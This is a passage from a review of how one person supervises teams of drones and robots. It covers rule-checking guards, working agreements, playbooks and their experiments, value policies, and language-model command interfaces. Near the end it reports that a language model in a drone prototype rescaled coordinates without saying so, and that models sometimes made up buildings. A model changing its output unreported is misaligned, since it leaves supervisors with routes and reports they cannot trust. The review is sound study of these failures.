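Suppose a drone in the flooded district is about to cross the helicopter pad. Software on the drone intercepts the command and translates it into the shared vocabulary. A component called a guard then checks the command against a copy of the rules stored on the drone and blocks it. Johnson and colleagues report that a check takes roughly ten milliseconds. An action that no current rule covers goes ahead with no significant delay.

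The rules are kept outside the robot's program, so a supervisor can read them and change them during a mission without rewriting any code. She can loosen them as she comes to trust a robot, or tighten them for one that is performing badly. The method does not suit the fast control loops that keep a drone steady in a gust, and Johnson and colleagues don't propose it for those.

Companies have adopted similar designs. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a software layer that checks every proposed action against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and map boundaries. The layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result, and it applies the same checks to quick reactions and long-term plans. This is the company's own account. Checking every action is stricter than KAoS, which checks only actions that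 relate to a current rule.

### Rules at work in robot teams

IHMC tried the rules with several robot teams. In a Mars exploration scenario for NASA, an astronaut asked a robot to take his picture. The robot was allowed to take pictures, but it was too far away, and a rule forbade it to move because of an earlier task, so the request failed. The rules then required the robot to tell the astronaut about the failure and, if he agreed, to try to pass the task to another robot that could do it. A second robot took over and beeped before it set off, as another rule required.

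The robots only needed to be able to move, beep and take a picture, because their teamwork came from the rules. The example also shows how a supervisor can learn about a failure without watching for it, which would help with the long unnoticed stops that Cummings and Mitchell recorded.

In a project for the US Office of Naval Research, one person managed four robots searching for a clear lane for a landing craft. A robot that couldn't identify an object had to ask for help. If the robots' communications failed, the network software could move robots to restore the connection, but a rule required the supervisor's approval first because an unexpected change of course might alarm her or disrupt the search. During the demonstration, the project team also put a staging area out of bounds, and the returning robots went around it.

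A rule can also include exceptions. In a transport security project, KAoS kept robots out of a restricted area unless there was an emergency. When a component called Kaa detected a fire inside the area, it overrode the ban for robots that could help. Kaa also changed what the robots could do as the official US threat level rose. The supervisor could state the exception in advance, but she depended on Kaa to detect an emergency. In the flooded district, sunlight on water might look like a fire to a camera, and the software would let robots into the area when there was no fire.

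IHMC's later demonstration on a naval pier in Pensacola, Florida, put two people and five robots into a single chain of command. A commander worked from a distance, while a lieutenant on the pier led a small team searching for an intruder. The robots had to acknowledge orders and report when they finished, except when people could see the result for themselves. They accepted orders only from their superiors.

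The team found the intruder in a narrow space behind obstacles. The lieutenant tried to send in a robot that could get through, but it didn't belong to his team, so the software rejected the order and displayed a message that he wasn't authorised. He asked the commander, who reassigned the robot by voice, and the lieutenant then steered it in by joystick. The rule prevented two people from giving one robot conflicting orders, but it caused a delay, so a search for someone about to drown might need an exception.

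These demonstrations show that software can enforce rules on real robots and change those rules during a task. IHMC didn't compare the teams with teams without such rules, so the demonstrations don't show how much the rules helped.

### Working agreements

A working agreement specifies in advance how the person and the software will divide a task. NASA researchers use three kinds. In the first, the software acts and then informs the supervisor. In the second, it proposes a solution and carries it out unless she intervenes. In the third, it offers several options and she picks one. The task has the same structure in each case, so designers can move it from one agreement to another as the software improves and people come to trust it.

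The coordinator might let the drones change their own routes around a power line and tell her afterwards. She might let them swap streets with one another unless she objects, but have them give her options for which rooftop the boat should visit first. She sets these rules before the search, when she has time to think about each task separately.

The right to veto a proposal protects a supervisor only if she sees the proposal in time. If she overlooks it until the time limit passes, she has in effect agreed to it. The waits caused by lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell recorded were, on average, far longer than the 30 seconds people had for a veto.

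Designers also need a way to choose between agreements. A commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks argues that current manuals and directives teach people to supervise agents only by approving or vetoing actions that follow from pre-programmed rules. It calls for a manual that rates a task's risk by how hard the task is for the agent, not the person, and that considers how much attention the supervisor has available. For example, if a drone's software often fails to recognise that a dark shape on a roof is a dog, the coordinator should keep that decision, even though a person can usually make it at a glance.

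Dutch researchers have applied a related idea to disaster response. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, argue that human-robot teams must adapt who does what to the situation, while taking account of trust and values such as safety, health and privacy. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, a 2021 thesis, tested such agreements in a simulation with a first responder, a team leader and a software agent. The agreements specified whom the agent should involve, how to notify them, and whether a task should pass from the person to the robot.

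Of the 24 people who contributed to the thesis, 13 were professional firefighters and 11 were specialists in human-agent teamwork from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Mioch and colleagues worked. The thesis concludes that agreements tailored to the user probably improve a team's performance significantly when decisions involve conflicting values. Because firefighters contributed, this finding is more relevant to real rescues than a test with students would be. But the specialists may find such a system easier to understand than most supervisors would.

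NASA's evidence comes from a different job, monitoring flights from a ground station. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, participants did this job with and without a set of features meant to make the automation work more like a teammate. Overall, they preferred having the features, but they judged the set as a whole, so their preference is weak evidence for any one feature.

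### Policy compared with playbook

Calling plays takes work during the mission, and a policy moves most of that work to before the mission starts. Suppose the drones have 30 conflicts over bandwidth or batteries in an hour. At 30 seconds each, the coordinator would spend a quarter of the hour resolving them. With a policy, she might spend no time resolving them, though she would have had to think through the priorities beforehand and would still need time to check that the results make sense.

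She gives up some predictability in return, because a value policy doesn't limit the drones to a known range of actions as a play does. She knows how the drones will evaluate their options, but what they do also depends on what else is happening. A small change in the weather or in another team's requests could send a drone somewhere else. A rule policy is more predictable in one respect, because if the guards work, she knows the drones won't cross the helicopter pad, even if she doesn't know where they will go.

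A policy works better than a play when something happens that nobody planned for. Suppose someone writes a policy, with houses in mind, that keeping sight of a stranded person is worth more than searching another street. That policy also covers a family on a drifting roof, whereas a search play stops at the edge of its area. But a general policy can also apply where its author wouldn't want it to. This one would keep a drone above a man who is safe on high ground and waiting to be picked up.

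Supervisors can combine policies with specific orders. Miller points out that a specific order already implies a value policy. If a commander assigns a unit a task and considers it the most important one under way, giving the unit the aircraft, fuel and bandwidth it needs must also have the highest value. He thinks specific orders usually bring a supervisor closer to the result she wants. When he wrote this, he had not yet built a system that combined the two methods.

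The coordinator could combine them by keeping a few rules in force throughout, calling plays for the searches, and using a value policy for whatever the rules and plays don't cover. If two plays need the last charged drone, for instance, the value policy would determine which one gets it.

### Conflicts, gaps and literal values

Suppose one rule requires a drone that has found someone to stay above them until the boat arrives, and another bans drones from the helicopter pad. If the person drifts towards the pad, the drone can't obey both. Conflicts like this are hard to find when engineers have written the limits into the code of several robots. KAoS can check the written rules for conflicts before they take effect, using a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows logically from the rules. It can resolve some conflicts automatically and reports the rest to the people who wrote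 the rules, who still have to decide whether staying above the person matters more than keeping the pad clear for a helicopter.

Conflicts in a value policy are harder to notice, because the software always produces a number. Putting the most specific statement first doesn't always resolve them. For example, one statement might give 0.9 to any request from the boat crew and another might give 0.2 to any request about the weather. Each names one property, so neither is more specific than the other. If the boat crew asks about the weather, the value depends on which statement comes first in the list.

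No policy can list every possible event, so the software also needs a default for events the policy leaves out. The value policy in Miller's diagram gives unlisted requests a value of 0.1. If nobody thought to list messages about the dyke, a warning that it is giving way would rank below a weather report, which has a value of 0.2. KAoS has the opposite default and permits any action that no rule covers.

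A default like that can be dangerous. Johnson and colleagues cite an accident in which an unmanned aircraft received an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots and obeyed it. The operators knew the taxi speed limit well, but the aircraft had no information about it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a policy could have provided an extra check. The check would have worked only if someone had written the limit into the policy, even though every pilot took it for granted.

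Software can also follow a value policy exactly and still do the wrong thing. The coordinator's policy, for example, gave the care home 8 points and an ordinary building 1. A drone with 20 minutes of flight left could search either the care home, which has many rooms, or ten ordinary houses at two minutes each. The houses earn 10 points and the care home earns 8, so the planner chooses the houses. The coordinator wrote 8 because she wanted the care home searched before any house, but the planner compares point totals, so nine houses outweigh the care home.

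She could raise the care home to 100 points. The planner would then send the drone there even if a fire crew had already emptied the building, unless the policy removed the points in that case. If every search earned the points, the planner might send the drone back repeatedly. She could instead write a rule that no drone may search a house until one has searched the care home. But if smoke hid the care home, that rule would stop every drone from searching the houses until the smoke cleared.

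Testing a policy on invented cases before the mission would expose some of these mistakes. Miller's method allows this, because the software can score a hypothetical situation as easily as a real one. The coordinator could enter the case of the drone with 20 minutes of flight left and see that the planner picked the houses. Johnson and colleagues also see experience in writing and testing policies as the key to using them well. They warn that a robot may be dangerous if it has too few constraints, and that too many will prevent a capable robot from doing all it could.

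### Few tests with people

Like the playbook prototypes, the bandwidth system had not been rigorously tested with people when Miller described it. Johnson and colleagues argued that policies give supervisors a more natural way to manage several robots, but they left measuring the benefits for later. In *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues describe how the KAoS software developed over five years in response to new technology and its users' practical needs.

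Experiments in which people change a planner's values come closest to testing a value policy with people. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) analyses two experiments in which people worked with scheduling software to control several vehicles, and examines what happened when the supervisor changed the objective function during the mission. Such a supervisor can see a poor plan and adjust the weights until it improves, which someone who writes a policy the night before can't do, particularly if the vehicles then lose contact. To test an advance policy, researchers would have to let people write one, expose the vehicles to an event those people hadn't foreseen, and ask them afterwards whether the vehicles did what they would have wanted.

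## Do playbooks improve performance?

When Miller first argued for playbooks, he had only prototypes, and nobody had measured whether playbooks helped. In later experiments, plays helped people direct small teams of simulated vehicles, most clearly when people could also direct single vehicles by hand. But people rated their workload slightly higher when they had both kinds of control, and flexible interfaces lost their advantage when a team grew from four robots to eight.

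### Capture the flag

The best-known tests used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which a person supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. People directed the robots with waypoints, plays or both. The plays were much simpler than those in Miller's combat prototype. Each was a behaviour programmed in advance, such as patrolling a border, whereas Miller's planner worked out a new plan each time a play was called.

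In the first experiment, the opposing team sometimes attacked and sometimes defended, and participants could not predict which. Participants succeeded more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. An unpredictable opponent makes this a fairer test of supervision because someone had to see what the other team was doing and choose a response, whereas a fixed routine might beat a predictable opponent without any help.

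The second experiment tested whether people still need manual control once they have plays. They performed best when they could use both, although they rated their workload slightly higher. This result supports Miller's view that a supervisor should be able to give orders at any level of detail. In the flooded district, the coordinator could call the search play for 12 streets and then steer one drone by hand to look under a porch. If she had only plays, she would have to leave the porch unsearched or call a play that also sent the drone elsewhere, and she would have to draw the routes for all 12 streets herself if she had only waypoints. The extra workload probably comes from having to decide which kind of order to give each time.

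### Four robots and eight

The third experiment varied how much choice people had. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes the eight interfaces that Furukawa and his colleagues compared. They differed in the kind of command a person could give and in how many robots each command covered. The commands were waypoints, plays and "superplays", which combined several plays into a team strategy of attack, defence or a mixture of the two.

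| Robots covered by one command | Commands available in each interface | Type of interface |
|---|---|---|
| One | Waypoints only; plays only | Restricted |
| All | Waypoints only; superplays only | Restricted |
| As many as the person selects | Waypoints only; plays only; superplays only; a free choice of all three | Flexible |

People performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Most of these interfaces were flexible only in how many robots people could command at once, and just one of the eight interfaces also let them choose the kind of command. The result therefore doesn't mean that plays stop working at eight robots. People also reported a lower workload with plays or superplays than with waypoints alone.

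Both Parasuraman and colleagues and Furukawa suspected that choosing how to command the robots had become too much work. With the most flexible interface, a person had to pick a kind of command and then the robots before giving the order. With eight robots, there are more groups to choose from and less time to think about each one. People did rate their workload significantly higher with eight robots than with four.

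To check this explanation, Furukawa simulated the supervisor. His model divided the work into recognising the situation, deciding what to do and giving the command. It picked a random time for each step from a suitable range and added up the demands on sight, hearing, thought, movement and speech. He ran the model 1,000 times for each interface and team size, simulating 60 seconds of play each time. The simulated workload rose with eight robots and was high for the most flexible interface, a pattern similar to people's own ratings.

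The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Furukawa had built much of the result into the model. He assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options. He also assumed that a supervisor has to step in more often with more robots. For the interfaces that let people select any number of robots, he set the chance of stepping in as follows:

| Command | Four robots | Eight robots |
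|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 20% | 40% |
| Play | 10% | 20% |
| Superplay | 5% | 10% |

With these assumptions, the model was almost certain to make eight robots harder than four. The first run gave workloads that were much too low for the interfaces that commanded every robot at once. Furukawa then replaced his assumptions for those interfaces with the ones in the table, and the fit improved. His model shows that the burden of choosing could explain the result, but so could other factors. For example, a team of eight robots may have enough spare members that a poor command does less harm, whatever the interface.

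The experiment gives designers reason not to add options on the assumption that a supervisor can simply ignore them. The coordinator might manage four drones better if she could command any group of them at any level. With eight, she might do as well with a few fixed groups, such as "north bank" and "south bank".

### The time it takes to change strategy

*Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman, 2006) studied how the type of interface affects execution times and the time people need to switch between tasks. Supervisors need this switching time, called the switch cost, when they change strategy as well as when they move from one robot to another. It may be longer with plays, because a play directs several robots together. With waypoints, supervisors can start a new strategy by redirecting one robot and deal with the others afterwards. With plays, they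 have to recall what each play makes the robots do, decide which one suits the new situation and predict how it will turn out. If no play fits well, they have to settle for the closest one. Supervisors who have both kinds of command can call a play that is roughly right and correct it with a waypoint.

Plays can also waste time if the situation changes while the robots are carrying them out. Furukawa writes that restricted interfaces leave people open to "negative effects due to suboptimal automation or unexpected events". For example, a robot patrolling a border may continue its patrol while the opponent's flag is unguarded nearby. A person using waypoints would send the robot straight to the flag.

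A delay of a few seconds would matter little to the flood coordinator most of the time. Even if each of her 30-second interactions took four seconds longer, her fan-out would fall only from 5 to about 4.5, and she could easily make up the loss if each play directed several drones. But the delay matters more when she has to change strategy because something has just gone wrong. If the dyke breaks, she will also need time to understand what has happened before she can choose a play to redirect the whole team. In a short game with a handful of robots, waypoints may be just as quick as plays, because there are few routes to draw and the person can see the whole field. Drawing routes for 50 drones would take far longer than choosing a play.

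### One call in place of six steps

US Army and NASA researchers tested plays on a different kind of work, in which a supervisor had to complete a fixed sequence of steps quickly. One unmanned aircraft marks a target with a laser and another one, carrying a missile, attacks it. NASA compares three ways of doing this:

| Control | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| Single tools | Arms the laser, marks the target, sends its position to the armed aircraft, switches to that aircraft, arms the missile and fires |
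| Scripts | Calls a script that handles the laser, switches to the armed aircraft, arms the weapon and fires |
| Plays | Calls the "prosecute target" play and fires |

The supervisor gives the order to fire in all three cases. In the simulation, people reacted fastest with plays, rated their workload lowest and were most accurate on a secondary task. NASA's charts of these results omit the number of participants and any measure of how much individuals varied, so they show the direction of the differences but not how reliable they are. The results probably come from a 2009 study by Lisa Fern and Jay Shively.

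The comparison also favours plays because someone had already written one for exactly this job, and it reduced six steps to two. Some gain in speed was to be expected. RoboFlag was a harder test because people had to work out which play to use, and sometimes no play was quite right.

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) later tested plays in a busier mission and found a smaller benefit. Each of six pairs of people shared three or five simulated aircraft. One member of the pair watched a building entrance in a town and the other watched a suburban road. As vehicles drove past, each person had four tasks, in order of priority: attack any military vehicle that suddenly acquired a gun, track other military vehicles, mark civilian ones as friendly, and answer text messages. Before attacking, a person had to confirm the target with the camera of a second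 aircraft, which they sometimes had to request from their partner.

Each pair worked in three conditions. In the manual condition, they drew the flight paths and pointed the cameras themselves. In the second, they also had three camera aids: one showed where every camera was pointing, another kept the same patch of ground in view as an aircraft moved, and the third linked two or more cameras to point at the same place. In the third condition, they had three plays instead: watch a place, watch a road, and prepare an attack. The attack play locked the cameras onto the target and put the laser and missile on standby, leaving the person to switch on the laser and fire.

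| Measure | Manual | Camera aids | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to attack, in the town | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Plays halved the time needed to attack a target in the town, but on the road the three conditions did not differ significantly. People with plays also marked about two more civilian vehicles out of every 30. But they answered fewer messages than people with manual control, and they did not track military vehicles any better. Fern and colleagues write in their summary that plays gave better performance overall, but the difference was significant only against the camera aids, not against manual control (66.2 versus 61.6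 per cent). Workload ratings did not differ significantly between conditions and were near the middle of the scale in all three.

The overall score also depends on how the researchers valued each task. A correct attack earned 50 points, an attack on the wrong vehicle lost 100, marking a civilian vehicle earned 5 and a correct answer to a message earned 10. A commander who cared more about messages might have ranked manual control first.

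The participants gave the camera aids and the plays the same average rating for usefulness, 6.75 out of 7, although their overall scores were much lower with the camera aids than with either of the other methods. This mismatch is a reason to treat favourable ratings of any such interface with caution.

All 12 participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had flown an aircraft or served in the armed forces. Fern and colleagues chose regular players because earlier research had linked gaming with performance on similar tasks. People this quick with a mouse may gain less from a play that saves several clicks. They may also have learned each method in two practice sessions more easily than an experienced officer would have.

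### Two flights in California

The Army and NASA researchers also tried plays with real vehicles. On 23 April 2009, at Fort Ord in California, they demonstrated control of four vehicles in an urban combat scenario. According to NASA, two were simulated military aircraft and two were real vehicles, the RMAX, a small unmanned Yamaha helicopter, and a ground vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University. The helicopter and the ground vehicle coordinated the drop of a load slung beneath the helicopter. The Air Force contributed a system for giving orders by voice.

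A second demonstration took place on 19 May 2011 at Fort Hunter Liggett, also in California and with Boeing as a partner. This time both real vehicles were aircraft, the RMAX and Boeing's ScanEagle, and two simulated aircraft flew with them. The researchers concentrated on the plays the Army wanted most: route reconnaissance, convoy support and help for troops under fire. In NASA's example of the last, one call sends out three different aircraft. A Predator watches from above and looks for ways out, a Shadow shows the surroundings, and a Fire Scout unmanned helicopter drops medical supplies.

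With that play, the supervisor makes a single request, and the software assigns each of the three jobs to a suitable aircraft. If she controlled each aircraft separately, she would have to remember what each one could do and coordinate the jobs herself. RoboFlag could not show the benefit of matching vehicles to jobs, because all its robots were alike.

The flights showed that a person could call plays for real vehicles outside a laboratory. NASA lists reduced workload and high situation awareness among the features of the 2009 demonstration, but it reports no comparison with another way of controlling the vehicles. In 2011 the researchers planned to collect data on performance and workload, but NASA's account includes no results, so the flights don't show that playbooks work better than other methods.

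### IMPACT

The US Air Force Research Laboratory later developed a more complete playbook called IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies). It is a prototype control station from which one person can defend a military base with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how IMPACT responds when the supervisor calls for air surveillance of a building. One piece of software recommends an aircraft, based on factors such as arrival time and fuel use. A second plans the best route that avoids no-fly zones. A third monitors the play while it runs and alerts the supervisor if, for instance, the aircraft is going to be late.

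This division of work resembles Miller's planner and event handler, and the vehicles are more varied than those in RoboFlag. Calling plays is only part of the supervisor's job. She receives a request in a chat message, works out which tasks it involves, calls one or more plays for them and checks that every task is done. When several requests are open at once, she has to remember which play belongs to which request. Frost and colleagues therefore built a Task Manager, a display that lists the tasks by priority and shows who is responsible for each.

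Twenty-four people evaluated the display. Half worked with a human teammate and half with a software one, and every teammate had their own vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the display an average of 4.38 for overall look and feel, 4.46 for how well it ordered tasks by priority, 4.42 for how clearly it showed the next steps, and 4.04 for its icons.

Users complained that they had to open a separate window to see how far a task had progressed. They also wanted a more obvious link between tasks and plays, and a quicker way to see how the work was divided. Frost and colleagues redesigned the display to meet these requests. Each task now has a bar that fills as its parts are completed, and a task and its plays share a colour. Separate columns show which tasks belong to the supervisor and which to each teammate.

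The coordinator could have the same problem. If she has called six plays for four emergencies, she may know that every drone is busy without knowing whether the search of the care home is finished. The supervisors at Fort Campbell were most overloaded when they had to piece together the state of the whole fleet, and a playbook that doesn't show the progress of its plays would leave a supervisor to do the same work.

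Frost and colleagues planned to compare the new display with the old one. Their evaluation measured what participants thought of the Task Manager. Participants never controlled the vehicles without plays, so the evaluation can't show how much IMPACT's plays contributed to the defence of the base.

### Serving vehicles in turn or commanding groups

In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) at Brigham Young University compared two styles of management in four experiments with 80 people in total. In the "sequencing" style, a person attends to one robot, leaves it to work and moves on to the next. In the "playbook" style, a person gives a high-level order to a group of robots, which coordinate among themselves. The researchers borrowed the word "playbook" from Miller but used it for any supervision of groups, and they did not build a playbook of his kind.

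People sometimes moved to the playbook style without being asked. Crandall and colleagues' participants, for example, spread their robots out and waited for goals to appear nearby. Goodrich and colleagues call this a "zone defence", after the tactic in team sports. They see it as a way of coping with overload, because the robots could not work alone long enough for a person to attend to each in turn. They conclude that a system should let a supervisor switch between the two styles as her workload changes.

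In another experiment, 11 people each used three simulated robots to tag three moving opponents. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same time to tag it. At random intervals, a game of Tetris interrupted the task, and people could neither watch nor direct the robots until the game ended. The experiment compared five control schemes, which ranged from steering each robot by hand to sending the whole team to a point with one command.

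The value of the team command depended on what the robots did when they arrived. In one scheme, they stopped and waited. Few people used the command, and it worked well while they were watching but poorly when they were interrupted to play Tetris. In another scheme, the robots started searching by themselves when they arrived and chased any opponent they met. More people used the command in this scheme. Compared with equally independent robots that had no team command, their robots made fewer contacts with opponents while people were paying attention, but many more while people were playing Tetris. People spent more of their attention on planning, and their plans kept working during the interruptions.

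The experiment had only 11 participants, and its five schemes differed in several ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the team command. Goodrich and colleagues conclude only that commanding a team may not always improve results but may change how people spend their time. That change could help the flood coordinator, who will be interrupted by calls from the hospital. A team that keeps working sensibly during those calls is more useful to her than one that performs slightly better while she is watching it.

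People can also be slower to notice problems when a robot needs less attention. In one experiment, sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving sums. They were significantly slower to notice that the robot had stopped when it could follow a series of waypoints than when they drove it by hand. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. A playbook would presumably need similar alerts, since it gives the supervisor even more reason to look elsewhere.

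### When manual control makes a plan worse

Goodrich and colleagues' last experiment seems to contradict the RoboFlag results. Thirty people planned a mission in which three robots had to cross dangerous ground without stopping and reach three different places, either at the same time or in a set order. Software calculated the possible paths, and the better plans were those that exposed the robots to less danger.

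People used four displays. One was a map, the only display that let them change a robot's path directly. When they changed one robot's path, the software adjusted the other two robots' paths to keep the timing right. The second display let them choose an arrival time from a list, and the third let them choose one from a graph of danger against time. The fourth let them adjust bars that showed the danger to each robot and to the team.

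Participants found the map significantly harder to use than the other displays, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more danger. The map was faster only when some areas were out of bounds. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that a supervisor may do better by adjusting the qualities of a team plan, such as its timing and risk, than by changing what each robot does.

In RoboFlag, by contrast, people did best when they could control the robots directly as well as call plays. The difference is probably due to what the software could calculate. In the timing task, the dangers were fixed and the software could find the least dangerous path for every arrival time, so people who changed a path by hand usually made it worse. The plays in RoboFlag involved no such calculation, and the opponent kept doing new things, so people often saw opportunities that the robots would have missed.

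In the flood example, the coordinator's planner can divide 12 streets among drones with different batteries better than she can, so she would gain little by redrawing its routes. But if she sees a hand waving from a window, she has information the planner lacks, and she should be able to send a drone there at once.

### Games, gamers and developers

The people who developed playbooks also carried out much of the research in their favour. Raja Parasuraman led the RoboFlag experiments of 2005, which Miller also worked on, and the two developed the theory of delegation interfaces together. The Air Force researchers evaluated their own display for IMPACT. Developers know how to get the best out of a system, and they tend to test it on the tasks they wrote the plays for. Fern and colleagues expected plays to help only to the extent that the available ones suited the task. Experiments with well-chosen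 plays therefore provide little evidence about missions for which nobody has written one.

Parasuraman himself was cautious about the early results. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, which he co-wrote with Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), says that RoboFlag had only "partially validated" the concept in a fairly simple game. It notes that designers had often expected an interface to help, tested it too little and discovered its problems later. For delegation, it names two risks to investigate, mental workload and the time needed to switch between tasks. It proposes a more realistic simulation in which one person uses two ground robots and a helicopter to clear a road of bombs before a convoy arrives. The researchers would block the road, cut the radio link or break a robot, and the person would have to change the plan.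 The RoboFlag results suggest that plays alone would do worst in those events.

Studies from other laboratories support the general idea more than playbooks themselves. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a study of urban search and rescue, gives a reason to expect that serving robots one after another will fail when they have to cooperate, because the person would have to predict what each robot will be doing when the others need it, and a timing error could spoil the joint task. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* tested people working with robots that divided roles among themselves. The software attached each role to a digital token and passed it between robots until one was able and free to take it. According to Goodrich and colleagues, the results strongly favoured this arrangement over manual control, although these first tests did not use the system's full ability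 to coordinate. The results support automatic teamwork, but the people in the tests were not calling plays from a library.

More recent research has moved towards realistic settings. *Psychologists on a Mission* (2026) describes field research on how future US Army leaders work with robot teammates during large training exercises. These exercises include the noise, fatigue and broken equipment that computer games leave out. They also make comparison harder, because the same leaders can't fight the same battle both with and without plays.

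## Can ordinary speech replace a fixed list of plays?

Plays take work to write and to learn. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, could let the supervisor say what she wants in her own words, which would spare her from learning plays and engineers from writing some of them. Systems built in 2025 and 2026 accept orders in ordinary language instead of menu choices, but they still carry out those orders with a fixed set of actions that engineers wrote beforehand. The software can also misread what the supervisor says.

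### One order, three designs

Suppose the flood coordinator's drones searched both banks of the river at dawn, making one pass over each street. A caller then reports someone waving from a back window on the far bank, and the coordinator tells the drones, "Have another look at the houses across from the school." She means the six houses across the river, and she wants two passes from opposite directions so that the cameras capture both the fronts and backs. But "across from the school" could also mean the row of houses across the road, and "another look" could mean a single pass.

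The simplest design uses speech to select an existing play. The software matches the operator's sentence to a play, such as a search, and fills in details such as the area and the number of passes. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) describes a similar system, which works out the user's intent from typed or spoken words and offers both fixed and customisable commands.

If the software picks the wrong row, the coordinator can catch the mistake when the play and its area appear on her screen. She already knows what a search involves, so she has only a few details to check. The software can also catch the mistake if it finds that two places fit her words and asks which one she means. Even if neither catches it, the drones will only fly over some streets and return.

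In the second design, a language model translates the sentence into a mission format, a kind of form that other software can check. The model might fill it in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Search for people |
| Area | Six houses on School Road |
| Passes | One |
| Drones | Two |
| Keep clear of | Hospital helicopter pad |
| Finish by | Not stated |

The checking software can confirm that School Road exists, that two drones have enough battery and that their routes avoid the pad, so the order passes every check even though it sends the drones to the wrong houses. The coordinator would be more likely to notice the mistake if the form marked School Road as a guess based on "across from the school". The software can query empty fields, but it won't find any if the model fills every field with something plausible.

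In the third design, the model composes a new plan, often as a short program. The plan could have the drones photograph the houses again, compare the pictures with the ones taken at dawn, and report any window where something has changed. No play in the coordinator's library does that, and it may be the most useful meaning of "another look". But the program must specify how close to fly and what counts as a change, and it may contain a bug even if the model interpreted the request correctly. The coordinator can't read a program in the middle of a flood, so other software would have to test it and show her the result.

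With any of the designs, the coordinator can best catch the wrong row when the routes appear on the map before take-off, because the lines are on the wrong side of the river. A single pass in place of two is harder to spot. After the flight, the drones report that they found nobody, just as they would if they had searched the right houses and found them empty. The coordinator might then cross the far bank off her list.

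### What a check can catch

GURU, the system that has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft, follows the second design. Grosvenor and colleagues let a language model translate a person's request into records in which each value has a type and a unit, with fields for its source and uncertainty. A separate rules engine then checks every consequential action against hard limits. If an action breaks a rule, the engine blocks it, lowers its ranking, starts a prepared fallback or refers it to a person, depending on how serious the violation is. For aircraft teams, the engine rejects any tactic that needs more active aircraft or better radio connections than the team has. A high score can't make up for a broken limit, so these rules work like a rule policy rather than a value policy.

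The best measurement of what the rules contribute comes from a different task, preparing computer models of the airflow around aircraft, where switching the rules off lowered one measure of the models' quality from 98 to 85 per cent. The tests with aircraft teams did not cover turning a person's sentence into a plan, because each aircraft received its course as a fixed label, such as "left flank" or "encircle".

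The rules also didn't keep the simulated aircraft apart. The flight controller penalised closeness, but weighed the penalty against progress towards the objective. In one comparison, a later version of the trained controller succeeded in 70 per cent of simulated missions, up from 56 per cent, but the share with a collision rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Grosvenor and colleagues propose making separation a hard limit that the software checks independently, but they had not yet done so for aircraft.

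When they compare GURU with other designs, they say that its language model "makes no consequential decision". The model doesn't set the safety limits, but it does interpret the order. In the flood, the model chooses between the two rows of houses, either of which the rules engine would accept, and that choice could decide whether anyone reaches the person at the window.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, check a different property, the order of events. They write the mission's rules, such as "put out the fire before carrying out the injured", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The software works out every permitted sequence of tasks from these rules. A language model then writes the steps for each task within those limits, a scheduler assigns the steps to the robots,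 and the supervisor confirms or corrects the plan at certain points.

A rule of this kind could resolve half of the ambiguity in the coordinator's order. If a drone had to photograph a house from both sides before marking a repeat search as finished, the drones would make two passes however the model interpreted "another look". But the rule would not change the search location, so they would still make those passes over School Road.

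A system that composes new plans also needs protection from programming errors. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A language model writes short programs and runs them in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. It marks places to inspect on an older aerial map, with the help of a model that interprets images, and shows them to the person before sending the drones.

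In a prototype, the language model also wrote the code that divided the places among the drones. One model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. Sautenkov and colleagues then moved routing and dispatch into a single fixed tool that the model can call but not rewrite. The software also rejects an answer if several buildings are evenly spaced in a straight line, because the model has probably made them up.

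The fixed tool works much like a play. An engineer wrote it in advance, it works the same way every time, and the model only chooses when to use it and which places to apply it to. Chen, Zhu and colleagues' robots likewise carry out each step with predefined actions. In both systems, the supervisor has more freedom in phrasing an order than the software has in carrying it out.

### How well do these systems work?

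Sautenkov and colleagues ran 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, searching for building fires, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills. In 244 of them (95.7 per cent), at least one picture sent back to the supervisor showed the incident. Five of the 11 failures happened because the model had marked no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software on board didn't report it.

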